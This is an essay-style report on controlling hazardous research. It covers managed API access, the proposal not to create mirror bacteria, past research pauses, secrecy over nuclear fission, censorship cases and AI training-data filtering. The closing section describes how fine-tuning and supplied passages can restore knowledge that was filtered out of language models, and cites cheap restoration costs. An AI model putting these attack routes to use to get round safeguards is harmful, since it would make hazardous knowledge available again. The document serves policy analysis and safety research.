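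Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people who already belong to well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that such checks would disadvantage newer, poorer and less conventional organisations, particularly in the Global South. One also warned that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

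Carter and Butchello reply that access through an API can reach more people than an open release, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to run the model themselves. This helps a poor laboratory that passes the checks, but not one that fails them. For such cases, one interviewee wanted a person rather than an automatic filter to assess each application. Feldman and colleagues suggest that start-ups find an established institution to sponsor them, or pay a third party to vouch for them. They expect little extra trouble for most researchers, who already need approval for grants and laboratory work. But sponsorship could give a possible competitor a say in whether a start-up gets the tool.

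The US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to certain human genetic data show how such gatekeeping can go wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues say in their preprint that the committees can take months to decide, that some of their decisions have struck scientists as arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. The researchers therefore call for clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. Appeals seem the most useful of these remedies because they also show how often the gatekeepers were wrong.

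Restricted access can also be profitable for those inside. Hindustan Times suggested that scarcity would let Anthropic charge premium prices for Mythos Preview, and compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. The credits and the later price cut to $8 and $40 per million tokens partly answer this concern. A better answer is that when a partner repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a small company that writes its own software doesn't get that protection until it can use the model itself. Anthropic has acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need advanced cyber capabilities, far more than it has given access so far.

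University researchers have reasons to avoid managed access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who sits on promotion committees, explains that these committees reward open code and open models, and that most would not count a restricted release as a meaningful contribution. Many laboratories also can't afford to host a model for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for the hosting, but that wouldn't change what promotion committees reward.

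Secrecy is especially hard on newcomers to a field. Someone new to biosecurity can't easily learn which topics are off limits, because a full explanation would spread the ideas her seniors want to contain, and because those seniors disagree about what to keep secret. She may defer to them without understanding their reasons, or keep to the few projects that everyone considers safe to discuss. Secrecy also makes policy work harder. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and it is hard to persuade a government to spend that much without describing the threat in some detail.

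A written guide with categories and harmless examples would help newcomers, as would a trusted person they can call before they post something. A guide can give readers hints about what experts fear, so its categories have to stay broad, and the experts best able to answer calls have little time. But without either, a newcomer may publish something dangerous because nobody warned her.

Outsiders also can't check claims about things they are not allowed to see. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that closed datasets make it hard for outsiders to judge what a model trained on them can do. When a developer calls its model too dangerous to release, the public can't tell whether the hazard is real or the claim is advertising. In software, whoever finds a flaw can publish the details once users have installed the patch. A dangerous biological design may have no equivalent of a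 patch, and its details may never become safe to publish. In that case, independent experts have to examine the design in private, and they need the freedom to say publicly that the developer is wrong.

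## When should the work not be done at all?

Even if a researcher carefully chooses whom to tell, any of those people may leak what they know, and someone may steal the result or post it by accident. She can avoid these risks by not starting the work or by stopping before it yields a result.

If dangerous research is not done, nobody can use its findings for defence. A team that keeps a dangerous finding secret can still use it to design a vaccine, or pass it to someone who can. If the team never does the research and the same danger later arises from nature or another laboratory, defenders have to start from scratch. One advantage of abstaining is that the team can usually change its mind and run the experiment later.

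A researcher deciding whether to start a project must guess what she will find and how dangerous it would be, because she doesn't yet have the result she could examine when deciding whether to publish. If she goes ahead and plans to hide a bad result, she has to keep it secret, and secrecy doesn't help if the danger is a living organism that might escape from the laboratory.

Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who served on the US biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, suggested three questions to ask before a risky experiment: whether it addresses a problem whose solution would clearly benefit humanity, whether a less risky approach could answer the same scientific question, and whether the researchers can do the work safely and securely. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop, records these questions. Imperiale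 thought the H5N1 experiments were worth doing because their question was so important, and he treated publishing the data as a separate issue.

His second question is often the most useful, because a researcher who finds a safer substitute can skip the experiment and still study the subject. But in a discussion of mirror bacteria, Gerald Epstein of RAND, a policy research organisation, objected that the framework was insufficient "if the risk is credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could outweigh that risk.

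### What would mirror bacteria be?

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form. No such organism exists. Evolution could not produce one from existing life because it proceeds in small steps, and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once. Scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

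In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in normal bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and a receptor shaped for a normal molecule may fit its mirror image as badly as a left glove fits a right hand. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to respond properly to mirror bacteria, they could multiply unchecked and kill their host. The same might happen in animals and plants.

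Outside the body, the viruses that infect bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and keep exposing people, livestock and crops to infection. They might not starve, even though much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, because some nutrients have no handedness. Yasmine Belkaid, one of the 38 and the president of the Institut Pasteur, told the immunologists' association AAI (2025) that finding more usable nutrients than people had expected was among the biggest implications of the work.

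Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They think countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics could protect only some of those at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Engineers could make the bacteria depend on a substance that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it. They therefore oppose creating even supposedly contained mirror bacteria.

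Researchers would give up little by not creating mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. This is the strongest part of the case for abstaining because it depends much less than the rest on uncertain predictions about immune systems and ecosystems.

The call for restraint is also more credible because some of the researchers making it had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, for example, had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. These researchers could be mistaken, but they have little reason to exaggerate the case against their own goal, and most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first.

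Their proposal would allow most related research to continue. They would forbid research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They want no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and research, and they think most work on synthetic cells of normal handedness should continue. To keep some of the knowledge needed for defence available, they would also permit open, international research on detecting mirror bacteria and on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, provided that nobody makes the bacteria or their key components.

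### How strong is the dissent?

Critics doubt that the danger is close. Adamala and colleagues put the capability at least a decade away. Jack Szostak, one of the 38, said it was "probably quite some ways off", and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates from 10 to 50 years. Rao's *Mirror bacteria could pose major health risks* quotes Tom Ellis, a synthetic biologist at Imperial College London, who told CNN that the risks were "very speculative" at such an early stage. If the danger is distant, there is less reason to hurry, but stopping is also easier because few scientists have yet built careers on the work.

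The dispute about immunity matters more. In *Mirror Image Biology*, a talk at the National Academies workshop, Kamat (2025) distinguished immune defences that depend on handedness from those that do not. The second group includes reactive oxygen species, which damage microbes, and antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill them. Kamat suggested that these defences would still work against mirror life, though perhaps more slowly. According to other slides from the workshop, antimicrobial peptides often rely on electric charge and depend little on handedness.

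The evidence on antibodies also conflicts. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibody production. The National Academies proceedings mention research suggesting that some antibodies prefer right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies that recognise a mirror bacterium, though nobody had tested this.

James Smith, another of the 38, told the workshop that a partial defence may not be enough, because patients who lack just one important immune pathway often die young and mirror bacteria might impair several at once. Smith represents the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the warning and asked the National Academies to hold the workshop.

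These doubts make a catastrophe less certain, but the benefits of creating mirror bacteria are still too small to justify even a modest chance of irreversible harm. The doubts are a stronger reason not to restrict the earlier steps, because an unnecessary ban on mirror molecules could deprive patients of useful drugs.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to stop. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and three colleagues call for more nuanced discussion of the technologies that could lead to mirror life. *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes their demand for "a clear, practicable line" that scientists and funders can apply to particular research. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the December 2024 warning.

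Workshop participants proposed possible lines but did not agree on one. Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, might be a red line. Joel Schneider thought that significant technical hurdles might remain even after someone made a mirror ribosome. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Setting a line earlier gives up more useful research but leaves more time to react if progress is faster than expected.

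### Did the warning spread the idea?

The 38 scientists could have quietly dropped their own plans. By publishing, they told readers that mirror bacteria might be extraordinarily destructive, which is an attention hazard. The *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, released with the article, acknowledges this hazard and says publicising a threat is not always the best way to reduce it.

The report gives two reasons for explaining publicly why mirror bacteria should not be created. The first is that well-intentioned scientists would probably have created them if nobody had raised serious concerns. Many had wanted to for years, and several funders had supported work towards it. Some of the most dangerous modifications might even have seemed like ordinary laboratory conveniences. If 38 people had abstained without explaining why, the others would have had no reason to join them.

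The second reason is that malicious or reckless groups could do little with the warning in the near term. To succeed within a decade, they would need an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and specialised supplies. A public warning makes legitimate scientists and funders less likely to help them unwittingly. It also starts the discussion of safeguards while the technical obstacles are still large.

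The idea had already been published. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* that said mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and a 2010 *WIRED* article that raised a similar concern. But a warning from 38 scientists attracts far more attention than an old letter. Al-Zawahiri's account of how his enemies' worries drew him to biological weapons suggests that public warnings can influence people who want to cause harm.

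Publication still seems the right choice, mainly because the scientists most likely to create mirror bacteria were those who would stop if they understood the danger. This reasoning would not apply to a weapon that one laboratory could build in a few months. The case for publishing also depends on what happens next. The publicity can't be undone and the technical obstacles won't last forever, so if the warning leads to no lasting safeguards, it will have advertised the danger to people who may later be able to create the bacteria.

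### Has anyone adopted the proposal?

By late 2026 the proposal had wide support but little force. On 9 March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief titled *Mirror Life*. *Mirror Life* calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. It proposes a dedicated global forum to define red lines and strengthen monitoring well before anyone can build such an organism.

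UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had gone further by recommending a precautionary global moratorium in a draft report of July 2025. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that no mechanism exists to enforce one. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety recognised the potential risks and supported further discussion, but also noted the value of mirror molecules for medicine.

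Some funders have also joined researchers and policymakers in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health. The Sloan, Packard and Gordon and Betty Moore foundations support the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Funders' positions matter because a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project needs large funders, although Charo warned that governments lose some influence over research when they fund less of it.

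Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (July 2026) that governments had not yet set out policy responses. For now, abstaining from mirror life is mostly voluntary.

Charo also warned about moratoria without a clear end. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human genome editing called for a halt to heritable changes until there was a "societal consensus", but did not define that term. She considers such a moratorium a disguised ban. Anyone who asks scientists to pause should say what evidence or decision would let them start again.

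### What ended earlier pauses?

Biologists have stopped work before, but never over a danger described in such extreme terms. The two best-known pauses and one that began in 2025 proceeded very differently.

| | Recombinant DNA | US pathogen funding | US order of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Scientists, voluntarily | The US government, which withheld new funding | The US government, which suspended funding |
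| Start | July 1974 | October 2014 | May 2025 |
| Length | About seven months | Three years and two months | Longer than the 120 days allowed for a new policy |
| What ended it | The Asilomar meeting | A new system of review | A replacement policy was meant to |

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying it might spread drug resistance or cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, several of whom worked on the technique, published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off the most worrying experiments. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

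Scientists appear to have kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but they continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976, although Charo points out that some states and municipalities regulated or prohibited certain research before the federal government did.

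The scientists had overestimated the danger, but they could hardly have known that without doing some of the work. By 1982 patients could use human insulin made by recombinant bacteria. A permanent halt in 1974 would have prevented that benefit, whereas a seven-month pause with a meeting already planned did very little harm. Mirror bacteria are different because scientists can get most of the foreseeable benefits without creating the bacteria.

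The second pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. That October the White House halted new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals. It asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily, and NIH later let some projects resume. The pause did not bind privately funded laboratories or foreign governments.

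The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them. By then the government had commissioned a long assessment of the risks and benefits, but the estimates remained very uncertain. Imperiale notes that data on laboratory accidents are limited and that nobody can know whether laboratories reported all of them. So officials had time during the pause to design a procedure, but they still did not know how dangerous the experiments were.

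An executive order of 5 May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways, until a new policy was ready. It also directed agencies to end funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China. The new policy was due within 120 days. A deadline does not help much if missing it has no consequences, and this one passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

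Both earlier pauses ended with rules for continuing the work, before anyone had shown that it was safe. The proposal on mirror life is stricter, because Adamala and colleagues would lift the restrictions only if compelling evidence of safety appeared, not if a meeting recommended better laboratories. Their proposal is therefore closer to a prohibition than to a pause, but it has a clearer end point than a "societal consensus".

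### Will someone else do it anyway?

A common objection to abstaining is that somebody else will do the work, so the researcher gives up the benefits and prevents nothing. The strength of this objection depends on how many others are close to the result. Suppose n groups work independently on a problem, and each has a constant chance of solving it, averaging 0.1 successes a year. The average wait for the first success is then 1/(0.1n) years, or 1/(0.1(n − 1)) years if one group abstains.

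| Groups at work | Average wait | Average wait if one abstains | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 6.3 months | 10 days |

If one group among 20 abstains, the result is delayed by ten days, which is rarely worth much. If one of two abstains, the delay is five years, and a group working alone can prevent the result for as long as nobody else begins. The objection that someone else will do the work anyway is therefore strong in a crowded field with large rewards. It is also strong when one determined person can do the work, as when the biophysicist He Jiankui implanted gene-edited embryos in women despite earlier calls for restraint.

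The table assumes that the groups do not help each other, but scientists usually rely on one another's methods and materials. Suppose one of the five groups supplies something the others need, and its withdrawal halves their chances of success. The average wait then rises from two years to five, a delay of three years instead of six months. Shevlane and Dafoe's concern about self-fulfilling predictions also applies, since each group may carry on only because it expects the others to.

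For mirror bacteria, the objection is weak for now. No small group could easily create them alone, and progress depends on shared steps such as making large mirror molecules. If well-intentioned scientists avoid the last few of those steps, a reckless group would have to do much more by itself. But the objection could grow stronger. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns in its brief that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would allow more people to attempt it.

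Some people may try to create mirror life despite the warnings. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect such people might reject the scientific concerns, believe they can control the risks, or think mirror life would make a controllable weapon. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, on collective restraint. They also advise against secrecy, because materials and skills are available around the world and hidden work would create mistrust.

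Kalra and colleagues want the United States to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. Fear of falling behind a rival, which can make "someone else will do it" persuasive to governments, makes sense only if getting there first or catching up brings some protection. A country that created its own mirror bacteria would gain no defence against a rival's, and it would add a second source from which they could escape.

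## Should a researcher watch others and try to keep them from the same result?

After a researcher abandons a dangerous project, other people may still reach the same result. The last two of the nine responses are to monitor whether they are getting close and to make it less likely that they succeed. Either response can reveal what she wants to contain, because people notice whom she questions and what she tries to remove.

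### How can monitoring give the secret away?

A researcher can read papers, preprints and conference programmes and reveal almost nothing about her own result, since researchers follow their rivals' work anyway. But this misses groups that haven't published yet, which are the ones she most needs to find, and she usually has to ask around to learn about them. If the engineer with the faulty sensor asks a colleague whether he has tested it below freezing, she tells him which test to run. Asking what tests he has planned for the winter gives away much less and may still get her the answer.

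Once she knows that a group is close, she can warn it. The warning may hand the result to people who would never have found it. Suppose that the group has a probability q of finding the result by itself, and would then publish with probability s. If she warns it, the group certainly knows the result, and publishes with probability w. The warning makes publication less likely only if

w < q × s

A group that is 50% likely to find the result and 90% likely to publish it if it does has a 45% chance of publishing. A persuasive warning that lowers the chance to 10% is well worth giving. If the group is only 5% likely to find the result, the chance of publication without a warning is 4.5%, and the same warning raises it to 10%. The researcher should therefore find out how close a group is before saying anything specific. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could justify addressing a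 whole field because many people in it already hoped to make such bacteria.

A government can withhold funding or support measures such as controls on materials, which a single researcher cannot do. But informing the authorities has a different danger, because officials may decide they want the capability for themselves. In 1939 physicists in several countries wrote to their governments about the possibility of a nuclear bomb, and those letters helped to start the programmes that tried to build one.

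### Making a result harder to find

Deleting unpublished notes attracts the least attention, but it destroys material that a defender might need later. If the notes were in a shared folder, old copies may survive, and anyone who notices the deletion can tell which file mattered. Leaving out citations to the work that led to an idea makes it harder for others to retrace the steps, but it also denies earlier authors credit and makes the argument harder to check.

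A researcher who asks a journal to hold back a paper, or a website to take something down, reveals to the staff which item is dangerous. She can reveal less by asking them to treat a whole class of material the same way, but they will then hide more work that is harmless.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

The best-known attempt to do all this concerned nuclear fission. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed it from letters, telegrams and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had wondered since 1933 whether one nuclear reaction could set off others in a chain and release enormous energy. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought that secrecy was alien to science and that his chain reaction would not work.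 They were right that the mechanisms he was then considering would not work.

In January 1939, in New York, Szilard heard that other scientists had split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with neutrons. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

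Szilard also tried to work out who else might be close. A secretary at Columbia had opened a telegram by mistake, and its mention of secret experiments convinced Szilard that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was studying fission. He was right about the group, but the telegram was probably about something else, since Joliot had not yet started when its recipient left Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot about the danger of a bomb and said he might cable later to propose restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He remarked that probably every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, and he did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

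The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. Fermi disliked withholding it, but he went along with the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more practical plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers.

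Joliot answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and then that he would publish. Weart gives several reasons for his decision:

- He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- His group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the margins of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr might have been more convincing.
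- If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb.
- Copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already found the same effect, so the secret seemed to be out.

Few of these reasons were judgements that the information was safe. Most were about whether other people would cooperate, and Szilard might have addressed some of them by sending a cable earlier, with a better-known signatory. By 22 April 1939, when the French group published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, the Columbia physicists had given up on secrecy and released their papers.

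### The physicists' own censors

Szilard kept trying. In February 1940 he finished a paper on how a nuclear reactor might work, sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal not to print it. He also persuaded a graduate student to hold back his doctoral thesis. He saw that secrecy was hardest on young physicists who had not yet established themselves, and suggested paying them extra for not publishing. The US government was little help. At a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

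That June the *Physical Review* printed a revealing paper by two physicists at Berkeley who had not seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just joined a National Research Council committee, and on his own initiative he began asking journal editors to send it papers related to fission before publication. The committee would let harmless papers through and show sensitive ones only to a limited number of scientists. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

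Within a few weeks this voluntary system covered American fission research, about 18 months before the United States entered the war. Breit's plan resembled the one Joliot had rejected, but by then German troops were defeating France. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also had an official position and could work through the editors, so he didn't need to persuade each laboratory separately.

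### What did the silence achieve?

The documents establish what the physicists published and withheld. Its effects on other countries are much less certain.

| Event | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The French group publishes in April 1939 | German physicists write to two government offices about uranium | Soviet physicists write to their academy for the same reason |
| Fermi withholds a measurement on carbon in 1940 | German scientists later get a wrong result for carbon and abandon it | The American figure would have corrected them and changed the course of the war |
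| Louis Turner of Princeton withholds a paper in 1940 | The paper does not appear during the war | Germany misses an essential clue |
| American fission papers disappear | A Soviet physicist notices and writes to Stalin in 1942 | His letter causes the Soviet programme |

The main example supporting secrecy is Fermi's measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, and the measurement showed that carbon was suitable. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. This caution is justified because Germany never gave its project anything like the American resources,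 and a correct figure would not have changed that. Secrecy also hindered allies. British scientists, following French colleagues who had escaped to Britain, also thought carbon was an unlikely choice.

Turner's paper is a weaker example. It predicted that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for releasing nuclear energy. Weart thinks it could have been an essential clue for the Germans. But Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker set out a similar idea in a secret report in Berlin in July 1940, so the information was evidently less rare than it seemed in Princeton.

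The disappearance of American papers was itself informative. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own discovery about fission. He found none, and saw that the leading physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Nobody can say how much the letter mattered. The government already had better evidence from Soviet spies, who had been reporting on the British bomb project since autumn 1941.

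Flerov's inference was strong because fission had been a busy subject. If a field normally produces an average of λ papers in some period, and they appear independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). That chance is about 14% for a field that averages two papers, so a gap there is weak evidence, but it is about one in 500 million for a field that averages 20. Breit's committee was therefore wise to let some papers through, though a censor who wants to avoid notice would also need to keep the best-known researchers publishing, which is difficult if they have moved to a secret laboratory.

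### Two cases of official pressure

Breit relied on scientists who trusted each other and feared the same enemy. In 1979, by contrast, the US government tried to suppress an article whose writer and publisher wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was stifling public debate. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist writing for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, had pieced together the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone with no access to classified documents.

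In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred The Progressive from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe an important freedom, but that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear annihilation, after which the right to publish would be worth nothing. This argument from irreversibility justifies a short delay better than a permanent ban. The government's lawyers then had to explain why the article was dangerous, and in doing so they publicly revealed that Morland had got something important right.

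During the injunction, which lasted about six months, a researcher on the magazine's side found reports on weapon design on the open shelves of a government library, which had released them by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter with similar information by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November to far more attention than it would have received in March. The article did not explain how to manufacture a weapon, and no one has shown that it helped a country to build one. But a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to reveal its sources, so this doesn't prove that the government's fear was foolish.

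The government handled cryptography, the study of codes, more gently. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new methods of encryption. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted it after protests. The NSA's director then asked for talks with academics. In February 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

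Voluntary review does less damage than an injunction, and an author who trusts the reviewers may learn of a real danger. But the NSA had a stake in the outcome, because strong public encryption would make some of its work harder. It also could not always explain an objection without revealing which codes it could break. A count of the papers it objected to would leave out any that researchers decided not to write.

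The arrangement could also fail in practice. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two new encryption methods. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. But a reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Encryption now protects payments and private messages around the world. A stricter review system might have delayed those benefits for years, and the delay would mainly have helped intelligence agencies.

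### The Streisand effect

*The Progressive*'s November issue is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information spreads it further. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand's 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house in a public online collection of pictures of the California coast. The photograph had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the site in the following month.

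Nonlinear collected three explanations for why censorship draws attention to information. People find censorship interesting whatever its target, they take it as a sign that the information is worth having, and it offends them. All three depend on somebody noticing the attempt. A researcher therefore runs little risk by never writing down a result, but a great deal by demanding that a journal retract a published paper. An organisation could in theory censor so routinely that nobody paid attention to any particular case, but it would have to survive the early scandals, and the routine censorship could itself cause a scandal.

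The effect may be much rarer than it seems, because successful suppression goes unreported. Suppose that of 1,000 attempts to suppress information, 600 succeed quietly, 380 fail without attracting attention and 20 cause an uproar. The rate of uproar is 2%, but a reader of the news sees only those 20 cases and concludes that suppression always backfires. Nonlinear quotes an author who noticed that most discussions of the effect reuse the same ten or so examples. We know about Breit's success only because the war ended and the physicists' papers became available.

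The same gap in the evidence makes suppression hard to defend, since nobody can point to the attacks it prevented. Suppression can also fail without causing an uproar. A takedown request that interests only 30 specialists will never reach a newspaper, but one of them may be someone who would misuse the information.

### Leaving hazardous material out of AI training data

Since 2025 researchers have studied a way to make hazardous information less available while leaving the original documents in place. A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and its developer can remove hazardous documents from that collection before training, so the model doesn't learn their contents and can't explain them. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because users can strip out safeguards that a developer adds after training.

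In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They used a relatively harmless set of biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A first filter flagged training documents that contained at least two listed terms, and a small AI classifier could then examine the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on the biology questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

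Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They aimed to remove a model's medical ability while preserving its ability in biology, a closely related subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing words and phrases did less damage to biology than removing documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medicine as an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

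In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to data filtering. They filtered out medical documents, then after every 50 steps of ordinary training took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of those documents. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data. This reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and largely preserved it on other proteins.

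The main objection is that someone can add the missing material later, as researchers did with Evo 2. All four groups tested this by training their finished models further on the excluded subject, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| Study | Material left out | Largest model (parameters) | What it took to restore the ability |
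|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology text related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Resistant to fine-tuning on up to about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical words and phrases | 1.8 billion | 13 times as many tokens as after an attempt to remove the knowledge from a trained model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents, with active suppression | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone |
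| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | At most about $80 of computing time |

Although the relative improvements are large, the obstacles are still small in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on roughly 20 billion tokens, so an attacker could undo the suppression, by their main measure, with about 0.01% as many. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that repeating one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, which anyone able to fine-tune a model can afford.

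Finding the right data may be a larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues relied on a collection of documents and test questions that had cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble. They did not release the set of documents they had filtered out, because it would have saved an attacker this work. A developer who filters carefully ends up with a catalogue of what she considers dangerous, and has to guard it. The data is much easier to find for viral proteins, since the excluded sequences are already in public databases.

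An attacker can also give the model a document instead of fine-tuning it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered hazardous questions well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, blocked this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the passage could read it without the model. That is a good answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for a long task in which the model helps to connect many documents.

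Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), every image-generating model tested produced unsafe images more often after fine-tuning on only safe pictures. The rate rose by about nine percentage points even for a model whose original training data contained no unsafe images. By contrast, harmless fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* did not bring back the biology that had been filtered out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

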